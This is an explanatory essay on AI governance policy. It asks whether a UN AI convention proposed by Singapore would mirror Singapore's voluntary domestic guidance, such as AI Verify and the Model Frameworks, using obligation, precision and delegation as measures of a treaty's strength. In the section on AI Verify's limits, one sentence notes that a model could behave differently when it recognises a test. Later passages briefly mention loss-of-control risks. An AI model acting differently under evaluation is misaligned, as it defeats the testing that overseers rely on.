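# Would an AI treaty drafted by Singapore be as voluntary as Singapore's own AI rules?

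## What the question asks and how a treaty's strength is measured

Singapore, a city-state of about six million people, has no general AI law and governs AI mostly by advice. Since 2019 its government has published guidance on how companies should build and use AI, released software for testing AI systems, and otherwise relied on existing laws, including consumer law. In *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, a 2025 article in Issues in Science and Technology, Manoj Harjani quotes the deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, describing the approach as a "very light touch in terms of regulation".

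On 26 September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments should "explore all options", including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, as Garekar reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets aims, principles and institutions and leaves most specific duties to later treaties called protocols. The UN climate convention is the best-known example. In the same week Singapore endorsed a statement, led by Norway and Finland, supporting binding government oversight of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

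Singapore has put few legal duties on AI developers at home, but it has suggested a treaty that might impose some worldwide. One could guess that it would draft the treaty as guidance, as it does with its domestic rules. There is also a decent argument that it would want binding duties. Most of the companies that build frontier models are American or Chinese, and Singapore's own law has little power over them. A small state in that position might want a treaty to impose duties on these companies that its own parliament cannot.

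### Two claims about the light touch

Light-touch regulation here means governing mainly by guidance, testing and existing law, with few new legal duties specific to AI. People who discuss Singapore's role in AI diplomacy can draw two quite different conclusions from this approach that are easy to confuse.

One claim is that Singapore's light touch makes it acceptable to both the United States and China. This is plausible, because heavy AI rules could shut out one side's products. In November 2026 the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that Singapore wanted to stay open to American, Chinese and other technologies so that firms could test, use and grow them there (Yew, *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*, 2026). But both powers have other reasons to deal with Singapore. In December 2026 the American official Jacob Helberg said he was "very impressed" by its cooperation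 with new US export controls, which are mandatory (CNA, *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'*, 2026). China has invited Singapore to join its proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (CNA, *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives*, 2026). The invitation is evidence that China finds Singapore acceptable, but much weaker evidence that light AI rules are the reason.

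The other claim is that Singapore's light-touch rules at home limit how strong a treaty it could draft. Officials might draft the kind of rules they already know how to run. They might also hesitate to write duties that their own government has declined to impose, since the treaty would bind Singapore too if it joined.

If Singapore's light-touch AI rules make Washington and Beijing more willing to listen to it but also weaken whatever it proposes to them, Singapore faces a trade-off. If the rules only weaken its proposals, it could toughen them at home without losing its standing with either power. If the rules don't weaken its proposals, its domestic record is a poor guide to what it would draft.

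### Voluntary and binding are not opposites

A voluntary framework is published guidance that organisations may follow, with no penalty if they don't. Singapore issued one in January 2026 for agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Launches Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as non-binding. A binding obligation is a legal duty. In a treaty, a state owes that duty to the other parties once it has joined.

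These definitions apply to different parties, because Singapore's frameworks address companies and a treaty addresses governments. A treaty could therefore be binding on governments but entirely voluntary for AI developers. For example, it could require every member government to publish guidance on AI testing that developers in those countries could lawfully ignore.

A treaty can also bind governments to very little. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) gives several examples. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer created real treaty obligations, but most of its substantive commitments were general exhortations. The climate convention requires parties to act on greenhouse gases only after considering their own national priorities and circumstances. The International Monetary Fund's articles oblige members to "endeavor" to adopt certain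 economic policies. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

Rules that start out non-binding can also become binding. The World Bank's detailed policies on environmental assessment and the treatment of indigenous peoples began as internal policies, but they become legally binding once the bank writes them into a loan agreement. An inspection panel then supervises compliance, often after private complaints. The same could happen with AI standards. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, built partly on AI Verify, its own voluntary testing toolkit, according to W.Media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026). Such a standard binds nobody by itself, but if a bank made it a condition of its software contracts, or a ministry made it a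 condition of its tenders, a supplier who skipped the tests would breach the contract or lose the sale. A treaty could also make the standard binding, with one sentence requiring each party to make developers test to it.

Abbott and colleagues point out that non-binding declarations may, over time, shape what states do and expect of one another, and that this practice can lead to customary law or a firmer agreement.

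### Obligation, precision and delegation

The word "binding" is a poor guide to a treaty's strength, so finer measures are useful. Abbott and four other scholars of politics and law proposed three, each of which is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

Obligation is how legally binding a rule is. A state that breaks a legal obligation owes reparation to the states it has injured, which may respond with proportionate measures. It also has to argue its case in legal terms, from the text and its exceptions, and cannot simply plead that its interests have changed. If the text is non-binding, other states can still protest and apply political pressure, but they have no legal claim. The strongest obligations are unconditional rules, such as the one that makes a diplomatic mission's archives inviolable at all times and in all places. Duties with reservations and escape clauses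 are weaker, and duties merely to try are weaker still. The scale ends with texts whose signatories expressly rule out legal force, as the signatories of the 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security did.

Precision is how clearly a rule states the conduct it requires. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is more precise than a ban on reckless driving. Vagueness usually weakens a treaty more than it weakens a statute. A country's courts can decide what a vague statute requires, but often no court can do this for a treaty, so each state interprets its own duties.

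Precise rules usually constrain behavior more than vague ones, but not always. In a footnote, Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean ten miles per hour less. The vague instruction slows them down, but a precise limit of 55 would not. An AI treaty could likewise precisely define its capability threshold, the level of ability at which extra duties or a halt would apply, and still set it above anything developers plan to build.

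Delegation means that states give third parties authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. For disputes, delegation rises from political bargaining alone, through mediation and arbitration, to courts that issue binding judgments. For rule-making, it rises from a forum for talks, through monitoring and the drafting of new conventions, to binding regulations and central enforcement.

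An invented clause on pre-deployment testing, which means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release, shows how the three work together. A weak version might read:

> The Parties shall endeavour, with due regard to their national circumstances, to encourage appropriate testing of advanced AI models before release.

And a strong one:

> Each Party shall prohibit the release of any AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations until the Agency has tested the model for the abilities listed in Annex A and certified that the model falls below every limit in that Annex. The Agency may amend Annex A by a two-thirds vote, and amendments bind all Parties. Any Party may take a dispute under this Article to binding arbitration.

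Both clauses use the word "shall" and could appear in a binding treaty. The weak clause only requires governments to try to encourage certain conduct. It leaves "appropriate" and "advanced" undefined and gives no outside body a role. A government that sent its AI companies a single letter could claim to have complied, and nobody could prove otherwise. The strong clause contains an outright prohibition and a number (chosen arbitrarily for illustration). It also gives an agency the power to test models and to change the limits, which changes every party's obligations.

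Most real agreements fall somewhere between, and they do so in different ways. Abbott and colleagues sort them by high and low values on each measure:

| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| European Economic Community competition rules | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances (1987) | High | High | Low |
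| Vienna ozone convention (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, a UN environmental programme (1992) | Low | High | Moderate |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Low | High | Low |

They give obligation the most weight, then delegation, then precision, and they warn against reading their ordering too strictly.

The European competition rules began as mostly imprecise provisions and grew into a rich body of law because the European courts had the power to interpret them and the Community's institutions could add regulations. A vague rule can become very demanding when a strong outside body has power over it. Governments know this, and at the 1998 Rome conference on the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for "clear, precise, and specific definitions" of each offence to keep the court's discretion narrow. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes more generally that precision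 can signal high legalization and low delegation at the same time.

This matters for Singapore because one of its more ambitious ideas concerns delegation. In October 2026 Wong called for an independent global body that could audit AI systems and tighten requirements over time, as Zaidi reported in *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies* (2026). A convention with soft, general duties and such a body might become much harder in the ten years after it is signed. If the body could audit only the systems that governments or companies chose to show it, the convention would probably stay soft.

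None of the three measures captures how much a rule demands. Abbott and colleagues explicitly treat a rule's content and strictness as separate from its legal form, and they also leave out compliance. Suppose a treaty obliged each government to send the Agency the name of its AI ministry by 1 January every year, with binding arbitration for any that missed the deadline. It would score high on all three measures but protect nobody. Frontier-risk advocates (the researchers, campaigners and officials who want legal limits on frontier AI because of catastrophic risks such as loss of human control) care about both what a text requires and whether it is binding.

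A treaty's strength can also change over time. The Vienna ozone convention was weak, but two years later states added the Montreal Protocol with its detailed legal controls. A weak first text can therefore be the first stage of a strong regime, which is the usual argument for starting with a framework convention. Other regimes did not harden in this way. The legal form of the whaling regime hardly changed over the decades, and international rules on exchange rates became looser when countries gave up fixed rates. Abbott and colleagues take no position on whether agreements tend to harden with age. Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that governments, firms and activists often prefer softer forms, so a soft agreement does not always reflect a lack of resolve.

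### Who proposes, who drafts and who consents

"A treaty drafted by Singapore" could refer to any of several roles. A state that proposes a treaty puts the idea on the agenda and may do nothing more. The chair of a negotiation runs the meetings and often merges rival proposals into a single text. A secretariat, the permanent staff of an international organisation, prepares documents and sometimes the first draft; the International Labour Organization and the World Intellectual Property Organization both draft conventions for states to consider. The drafter is whichever of these prepares the text that the others negotiate from. The states that join must consent to the treaty, normally by signing and ratifying it, and many treaties let them attach reservations to particular duties when they do.

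A state that proposes a treaty can immediately lose control of the idea if other delegations write a text it would never have written. Even a state that controls the drafting cannot make others join. If the United States and China stayed out of an AI convention, its strictest clause would not bind the two governments with the most authority over frontier developers. The claim that Singapore is acceptable to both powers therefore needs to specify the role in which it is acceptable. Washington and Beijing might welcome a Singaporean chair and still reject the text that the negotiations produced.

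Singapore has people with experience chairing international talks. Its ambassador Burhan Gafoor chaired the UN working group on cybersecurity from 2021 to 2025, according to Singapore International Cyber Week's *Speaker – Ambassador Burhan Gafoor*. Singapore also hosts discussions on AI safety, including a scientific conference that its digital minister, Josephine Teo, opened in May 2026 (*Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, 2026). Hosting these discussions is useful, but it doesn't give Singapore a role in drafting a treaty.

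Singapore has so far only proposed a convention, and tentatively. Balakrishnan's UN speech raised it as an idea to explore. At the Asia Society in New York he asked whether the world needs a UN convention on AI, and cited the law of the sea and climate treaties as precedents, according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026). At a leaders' meeting that Norway and Finland convened in late October, Wong proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). He suggested that interested countries could launch it together, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026). As of early December 2026 Singapore does not appear to have offered to chair or host negotiations on a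 convention or to write the text, and it has published no draft. Any account of what a Singapore draft would contain is therefore an inference from its other texts and its ministers' statements.

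## Singapore's rules at home, 2019 to mid-2026

There is no draft convention to read, so the nearest evidence is the rules Singapore has already written. Its guidance on AI carries no penalties, but anyone who uses AI to break its laws on personal data, online content or cybersecurity can face large ones. Officials drafting a treaty could follow either approach, so it matters why the government chose guidance for AI and law for other digital problems.

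### Seven years of guidance

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government board that regulates and promotes the digital industry, launched the Model AI Governance Framework in Davos in 2019 and revised it in 2020. Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, trace its advice to two principles: AI used in decisions should be transparent, explainable and fair, and it should put human interests first. A company that follows the framework makes named staff responsible for AI risks, decides how far humans should take part in each kind of decision, manages its data and models, and tells customers how it uses AI.

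To help companies decide how much to involve humans, the framework offers a matrix of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. An online shop could let software recommend shoes unsupervised because a bad suggestion would do little harm, but a hospital would want a doctor to approve each treatment its software recommends. The framework's other practical advice includes keeping separate datasets for training and testing a model and giving people a way to ask for a review of a decision, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify* (2023).

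The framework covers organisations that deploy AI at scale but not the development phase, so it gives little guidance to a laboratory deciding how to train a model. It sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. More than 60 companies gave input and feedback on it, according to *Singapore's Approach to AI Governance* (Yeong, 2022).

The central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, took the same approach in finance. It published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in late 2018, then worked with 31 financial institutions on software for checking models against those principles.

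IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA set up, finished a separate framework for generative AI in May 2024. Allen and colleagues list its nine parts as accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance, safety research, and AI for the public good. The framework addresses model developers by recommending a first set of safety evaluations for large language models, covering robustness, factual accuracy, bias, toxic output and data governance. None of these evaluations tests for dangerous abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks. The framework also raises the idea of no-fault insurance, which would compensate people harmed by AI without requiring them to prove who was to blame.

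Singapore had already recommended incident reporting to companies when Wong proposed an international reporting pilot in October 2026. This is mild evidence that Singapore's diplomats draw on its domestic guidance.

In 2024 the government also designated a research centre at Nanyang Technological University as the Singapore AI Safety Institute. IMDA sets the institute's policy and represents it abroad, and the centre does the technical work with a $50 million grant that began in 2022. Its staff test whether models behave safely in languages other than English, and they worked with South Korea's institute to test whether AI agents leak data during routine office tasks. The institute's account of its work mentions no power to demand a model from a developer or to stop a release. Access to frontier models therefore depends on the developers' agreement. In October 2026 Anthropic signed a memorandum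 with the digital ministry and pledged technical exchanges on evaluating its models, as Koh reported in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (2026).

The agentic AI framework of January 2026 is for organisations that deploy agents, whether built or bought. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), advises them to choose suitable tasks, limit what an agent can access, require human approval at significant points, test and control the agent throughout its life, and train its users. A company that lets an agent pay invoices, for example, might cap each payment and require a manager to approve anything larger. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model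 AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

Such guidance can become harder to ignore. In July 2026 MDDI told Parliament that sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for future policy. Lim How Khang, who teaches law and computer science at Singapore Management University, expects some frameworks to become more binding in practice through procurement, insurance and the checks large companies make on suppliers (*Assurance as Infrastructure*, 2026).

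### A lender takes its model through AI Verify

AI Verify, which Singapore launched in May 2022, is the most concrete of the voluntary instruments. It consists of a list of criteria and a software toolkit that companies use to test their own systems. The AI Verify Foundation now maintains it, and the foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) shows what a company gets at the end of testing. The sample covers an invented lender, ABC Company Pte Ltd, with a simple statistical model that predicts whether a loan applicant will default.

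The lender runs the toolkit on its own computers, so its model and data stay in-house. It loads the model file and test data, and the toolkit then runs black-box tests, which feed inputs to the model and examine only the outputs, according to the foundation's *How It Works*. These technical tests cover three of AI Verify's eleven principles. For the other eight, and for part of those three, the lender works through a checklist and records whether it has documents showing that it followed each recommended process.

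| Principle | Technical test | What the process checks look for |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | None | Information for users about the system's purpose and limits |
| Explainability | Which inputs drive the predictions | A preference for models that people can interpret |
| Reproducibility | None | Logs, and records of where data came from |
| Safety | None | Risk assessments and plans for the remaining risk |
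| Security | None | Security reviews at each stage of development |
| Robustness | Accuracy on altered data | A review of what could lower accuracy |
| Fairness | Error rates across groups | A strategy for choosing fairness measures |
| Data governance | None | Records of data lineage and legal compliance |
| Accountability | None | Management oversight of development |
| Human agency and oversight | None | A defined role for humans who can take control |
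| Inclusive growth and well-being | None | Attention to effects on society and the environment |

The explainability test found eight inputs that drove the predictions, including income, age, gender and race. The accompanying recommendation is for the lender to consider sharing these factors with stakeholders, or to group them into broader categories if disclosure would expose trade secrets. It leaves the lender to decide whether to use race at all.

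In the robustness test, the model's accuracy fell from 50% on the original data to 26% on altered data. The report flags the drop as large and suggests training on noisier data. It passes over the 50%, although a model that sorts applicants into two groups and is right half the time may be doing no better than a coin toss. (The data are mock data, so nobody lost a loan over this.)

The lender selected gender, not race, as the sensitive attribute, so the toolkit compared error rates for two gender groups and didn't test for racial bias. On one measure, the share of the model's positive predictions that were wrong, the groups differed by 0.04 for one outcome and 0.01 for the other. The report recommends no further action if the company considers such a gap negligible and acceptable.

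The lender also completed 85 process checks. It answered "yes" to 32, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. Several of the "no" answers concern basic precautions, such as a security risk assessment at the start of development. The lender gave no reason for the gap in explainability. The report warns of the possible consequences and advises the company to review its choices from time to time.

The document has no overall grade. All three technical tests count as "successfully run", which means that the software finished. A company could give this document to a customer as a genuine AI Verify report, or it could keep it private. A careful customer would learn a good deal from it, especially from the 29 "no" answers, but would have to ask for it first.

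### What AI Verify cannot establish about a frontier model

The 2022 toolkit was not built for the systems that worry frontier-risk advocates. The foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) lists supervised-learning models as the ones the toolkit supports, meaning models that learn from labelled examples to sort cases or predict values. A tester can check whether the lender's model predicted a default correctly, but there is often no answer key for an essay, computer program or plan written by a frontier model. The toolkit also has to load a copy of the model, and most companies in Singapore that use a closed frontier model reach it over the internet and have no copy.

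The foundation has other tools for applications built on language models. Its 2024 primer explains that these tools run safety and capability benchmarks and automatically try to provoke bad outputs. In May 2025 the foundation also extended its process checks to generative AI, and the current *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 106 of them across the same eleven principles. These changes are a real improvement, but a benchmark only shows how a model responded to the prompts in it. A model could do well on every benchmark and still be able to help an expert attack a power grid, or behave differently when it recognised a test. The process checks have a similar weakness, because a "yes" records that a document exists, and a laboratory could perfectly document a risk assessment that misjudged the risk.

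The first version of AI Verify also had no pass marks. The Future of Privacy Forum reported that this was because the technology and the methods for testing it were changing too fast, and that IMDA intended to add thresholds later. In the meantime, companies chose their own benchmarks, according to *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, published at the launch. Unless someone else sets a threshold, no test result can bar a company from releasing its system.

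When the AI testing toolkit was launched, the Ministry of Communications and Information said that the toolkit sets no ethical standards and does not guarantee that a tested system is safe (*Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*, 2022). After a 2025 pilot on generative AI, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation concluded that human experts were essential at every stage of testing, from designing the tests to interpreting the results (EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy*).

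### Who uses the tools

Evidence on the uptake of AI Verify is limited. At the 2022 launch, the ministry named ten organisations that had tried it or commented on it, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and DBS Bank. A year later, Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023) reported that over 50 companies had expressed interest. Neither figure shows how many companies tested a product that they then sold.

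A 2025 pilot that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testers involved more than 30 organisations, according to the AI Verify Foundation. Between February 2025 and May 2026, the programme that grew out of it tested 30 applications from 14 sectors, or about two a month, GovInsider reported in *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). By comparison, the Singapore government promised to help 10,000 enterprises adopt AI over three years in its 2026 update to the national AI strategy.

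The government does not appear to have published how many companies follow the Model Frameworks or complete an AI Verify report, and it may not know. Companies run the AI Verify toolkit privately and do not have to share the results. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell how well the voluntary system is working.

As one remedy, Teo announced a scheme in May 2026 to accredit private firms that independently test AI systems for others. Accreditation should make it easier to find a competent tester, but companies can still choose not to hire one.

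### Why the government prefers guidance

Ministers mostly defend the light touch as a way to keep up with a changing technology. Besides his remark about a "very light touch", Gan called Singapore's approach "nimble" and pointed to its "elaborate code of conduct", according to Harjani in Issues in Science and Technology. Teo gave a different reason in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). She accepted that guardrails would very often mean "regulations and laws", but warned that badly targeted rules could give citizens a "false promise" of protection.

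This is a fair point about laws that require tests. If the available tests can't detect a danger, a legal duty to pass them leads to certified models that are little safer. MDDI relied on the same idea in February 2026, when the MP Cai Yinzhou asked how it would audit models against the Model Framework. It replied that testing standards and technical solutions were "still developing" and that policy would follow as they matured. However, the argument doesn't cover every binding duty. A government can require developers to report serious incidents, keep records or admit inspectors before it has a reliable test for dangerous abilities.

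Attracting companies is another motive, although ministers usually state it less directly. In her foreword to the 2026 strategy update, Teo says the government wants to make Singapore "a leading hub for AI innovation". According to the update, more than 70 companies have set up AI centres in Singapore, and Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research Asia are among the laboratories with a local base. Allen and colleagues read the 2019 framework as a sign that Singapore welcomed business, and also as a claim that it would insist on some minimum standards.

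Teo denies that safety and business conflict. In her February 2026 keynote on AI agents, she told companies to treat safety assurance as a "strategic competitive advantage", because customers would prefer a product whose maker could show that it was safe. Her argument works best when the buyer bears the risk. A bank has good reason to avoid a chatbot that misinforms its customers, but much less reason to pay extra for a model that is harder for strangers to use in a cyberattack on someone else.

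Singapore is also mainly a user of frontier models, a position Teo likes to explain by comparing AI to aviation. Singapore makes neither Boeing nor Airbus jets, she said, but it runs a large air hub and so has to care about aircraft manufacturing, maintenance and air traffic control. The comparison is a good one, but it is an odd defence of voluntary rules, because airlines can't opt out of maintenance standards and a country that buys all its aircraft abroad depends heavily on binding rules that other governments enforce.

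Relying on foreign AI models can also make a country cautious about regulating them. In July 2026, after a US order had barred foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, the MP Kenneth Tiong asked how Singapore would keep its access to frontier models. MDDI replied that these models met only a small proportion of demand, and that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access to them. It said Singapore would deal with several providers and make the most of what remained available. Singapore's government might reasonably fear that strict local rules would give developers another reason to withhold their models, though the ministry did not say so.

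Critics accept many of these constraints but still think the system leaves too much out. Allen and colleagues doubt that voluntary compliance will secure accountability in the long term, and suggest that a more enforceable structure could help. Harjani argues that most discussion of AI governance concerns accidental harm from biased models, while deliberate misuse and attacks on AI systems get too little attention. He also notes that Singapore has stayed out of the debate about superintelligence and concentrated on what it can deal with now.

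Members of Parliament have pressed the ministry on what would make it change its approach. In October 2025 Andre Low asked for a specific plan to regulate high-risk agents. MDDI cited existing laws, sector guidelines and its own trials, and said many of the risks were extensions of old ones. In May 2026 Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the agentic framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI said it would monitor how sectors used agents and adjust the framework as necessary, but did not specify what would trigger enforceable standards. The next day it answered Cai's question about who pays when a language model causes serious harm despite reasonable precautions. MDDI wrote that the courts could apply contract law and the law of negligence, and that it would study whether gaps remained.

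MDDI gave Alex Yeo the fullest answer in July 2026. It told him that regulation depends on how people deploy a technology, what kind of harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. If those measures don't work and officials can design a suitable response, the government will act. This test is sensible, but it has no numbers or date. It scores low on precision by the measures in the previous section, and the government alone decides when it is met.

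### Where Singapore did legislate

Singapore's other digital laws are strict. Ministers can order a website to correct a statement, and police can order a platform to take down a scam. Lim How Khang describes these laws as an enforced floor beneath the voluntary guidance. The table gives a main duty under each of six statutes and, where the statute sets one, the maximum penalty for a typical breach.

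| Law | Main duty | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Act (2012) | Organisations must follow rules on collecting, using and disclosing personal data | Up to S$1 million, or 10% of turnover in Singapore for larger organisations |
| Cybersecurity Act (2018) | Owners of critical computer systems must report serious incidents | Fine of up to S$100,000, two years in prison, or both |
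| Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (2019) | Publishers and platforms must obey a minister's order to correct or remove a false statement of fact | Fine of up to S$1 million for a platform; for an individual, up to S$20,000, a year in prison, or both |
| Online Criminal Harms Act (2023) | Online services must obey directions to act against scams and other crimes | Fine of up to S$1 million for a large platform that ignores a directive to adopt safeguards |
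| Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act (2024) | Nobody may publish online election advertising with faked content about candidates | Fine of up to S$1 million for a social media service that ignores a removal order |
| Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act (2025) | Online services must act on notified or reported harmful content | Criminal penalties for disobeying the online safety commission |

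Singapore uses these powers. Its data protection commission has published enforcement decisions since 2016, and it imposed penalties totalling S$1 million after a breach at SingHealth, a public healthcare group. In September 2025 the authorities issued Meta the first directive of its kind under the Online Criminal Harms Act, over impersonation scams. By early 2026 they had issued three more, to Meta, Apple and Google, all foreign companies.

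Parliament can also move fast. It passed the election amendment in about five weeks in late 2024 because existing law on falsehoods did not squarely address deepfakes of election candidates. The bill contained the first express mention of artificial intelligence in Singapore's laws, according to Legal 500. It listed generative AI as one of the ways to fake content, and the ban covers even a crude edit made in ordinary photo software. Changes to the criminal law in 2025 made it easier to prosecute people who use generative AI to produce sexual images of children, whether or not a real child was involved.

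The 2025 online safety law shows how the government decides who should have a duty. Platforms had always argued that they didn't create the abusive images their users posted. Teo said the government accepted this point and required platforms to remove the material once someone told them about it.

Financial and health regulators already have power over the organisations that use AI in their sectors. The Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on AI risk guidelines in November 2025. These are guidelines, but banks know that the same authority imposed S$27.45 million in penalties on nine financial institutions in July 2025, in cases unrelated to AI. AI software that counts as a medical device needs a licence and registration. In a trial run by the health regulator, selected public hospitals can skip both in return for safeguards such as clinician oversight and notice before deployment. Drugs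 discovered with AI must meet the same standards of quality, safety and efficacy as other drugs, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore Ministry of Health addresses AI-developed drugs and patient data safeguards*.

### Does frontier AI fit the pattern?

One possible explanation is that Singapore legislates when a harm is clear and it can identify an offender and enforce the rule at home. Election deepfakes fit this well. Voters can see the harm, polling day sets a deadline, and the government can order a platform to remove the video. Scams fit too, since victims report losses and the police can find the bank or messaging service involved.

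Other laws fit less well. The falsehoods law lets a minister judge whether a statement is false and whether the public interest requires action, so the harm can be a matter of opinion. Cyberattackers may never be identified, but the Cybersecurity Act places duties on the owners of the systems under attack, who are easy to find. Enforcement also extends beyond Singapore's borders. Lim How Khang notes that designated providers of foundational digital services can face codes, standards and incident-reporting duties wherever they host the service.

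The laws all place duties on someone Singapore can enforce them against, such as a bank, a hospital, a platform with users in Singapore or the operator of a power station. Often this isn't the person who caused the harm. Political pressure matters as well. Lim How Khang observes that the system moves fastest on harms that citizens can see, and Teo has said that nearly every policymaker she meets is upset about AI-generated abusive images.

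Frontier AI fits this pattern badly. Singapore's voters have not experienced its most serious possible harms, including loss of human control. In July 2026 Teo said that the risks of AI agents were "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*, 2026). If the model itself fails, or an AI-enabled cyberattack comes from abroad, there may be no company in Singapore that a regulator could hold responsible. Lim How Khang calls such risks the hardest for the present system to reach, and expects security agencies or future legislation to deal with them.

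Parliament could still make incident reports or proof of testing a condition of selling access to a frontier model in Singapore, because the developer has customers there, much as Meta does. Singapore would have less influence over how developers train their models. Meta can change what Singaporean users see on Facebook without overhauling its business, but a rule about training would affect the same model that the developer sells everywhere else. A developer unwilling to change that model for six million people could leave. Uncertainty about the danger isn't a complete excuse for not legislating either. The law minister, Edwin Tong, said in July 2026 that Singapore no longer drafts laws only for today's technologies, according to CNA's *Singapore laws must keep pace with technologies yet to be invented* (2026).

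If the United States and China joined a treaty, Singapore's small market would no longer be an obstacle, but the shortage of reliable tests would remain. A Singaporean drafter who took the ministry's answers to Parliament seriously might be readier to write binding duties to report incidents and allow inspection of AI systems than a binding threshold for release. This is an inference from the domestic record, and the stronger safeguards the government has been studying since October 2026 could change it.

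## Guidance Singapore wrote with other countries, 2024 to mid-2026

The texts Singapore has written with its neighbours and with foreign scientists are better evidence of how it would draft a treaty than its domestic rules are, because a treaty drafter has to satisfy other governments too. The most useful is a guide for Southeast Asia, because it can be compared line by line with an earlier Singaporean text.

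### The ASEAN guide beside its Singaporean model

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), then a group of ten countries, endorsed the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024. IMDA, the Singaporean board behind the Model Framework, led the work and consulted the other members, partner governments and companies, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*.

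The core of the guide comes almost word for word from the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) by Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC). That framework groups its advice to companies under four headings. ASEAN (2024) uses the same four, in the same order and with the same short descriptions. Both texts even contain the same grammatical error in the phrase "a methodology to aid organisations in setting its risk appetite".

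ASEAN also kept Singapore's harm matrix. A footnote to the PDPC's matrix lists other factors a company might consider, such as whether a harm can be reversed and whether human approval is practical. It gives high-speed trading and driverless vehicles as examples where approval isn't practical. ASEAN moved the footnote into the main text and kept both examples.

| Subject | Singapore, 2020 | ASEAN, 2024 |
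|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Guiding principles | Two | Seven |
| Areas of advice to companies | Four | The same four |
| Choosing the level of human involvement | Matrix of likelihood and severity | The same matrix, plus three risk tiers |
| Example of a human supervising an AI system | A driver using satellite navigation | A driver in a self-driving car |
| Cyberattacks | Leaves out catastrophic failures that they cause | Advises on protecting AI systems from them |
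| Advice to governments | None | Separate national and regional sections |

The longer list of principles doesn't show that other governments overruled Singapore. ASEAN added security, privacy, accountability and robustness, most of which were already principles in Singapore's AI Verify. They could also have come from the EU's ethics guidelines or UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, both of which the drafters consulted.

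ASEAN's risk tiers are slightly more precise than Singapore's matrix, which left companies to decide what each corner meant for them. ASEAN advises that humans should closely control any system in the high-risk tier, so that it can't make dangerous decisions by itself. But each company still sorts its own systems, so a lender could put its loan model in the medium tier without anyone checking.

The advice to governments is new and mostly about promoting AI. Its five recommendations are to train workers, support start-ups, fund research, encourage companies to use governance tools and teach the public about AI. None is to pass an AI law or set up a regulator. The guide gives AI Verify as an example of a useful tool, and three of its six case studies are set in Singapore: a system that predicts hospital bills, the government's own language-model products and a learning system for schools. ASEAN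 (2024) called the guide "business-friendly" in a bulletin for companies.

The guide, whose drafting Singapore led, also recommended a regional working group on AI governance. ASEAN set one up the following month, and Singapore's IMDA chairs it.

### The generative AI expansion

That working group then expanded the guide to cover generative AI, and ASEAN's digital ministers launched the expansion in January 2025. ASEAN (2025) organises its advice into nine parts, from accountability to AI for the public good. The parts have the same names and order as those in the AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), which Singapore had finished eight months earlier.

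The contents changed more than the headings. Singapore's framework gives suggestions to companies that develop models, while the expansion gives them to ASEAN as an organisation and expressly leaves out recommendations to national governments. Each set of suggestions in the expansion is titled "Areas for ASEAN to explore". The sets on incident reporting and on dividing responsibility between developers and their customers, for instance, contain nothing yet that a company could comply with. On incident reporting, ASEAN suggests that the region develop a common understanding of what an incident is and how to track one. On dividing responsibility, it suggests forums that might one day produce a voluntary framework.

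The expansion has a short section on frontier risks, titled "for future consideration". It covers help with weapons, loss of control and AI agents that pursue goals harmful to people. At the time, ASEAN saw broad agreement that existing systems could not become independent of human control, and recommended further study.

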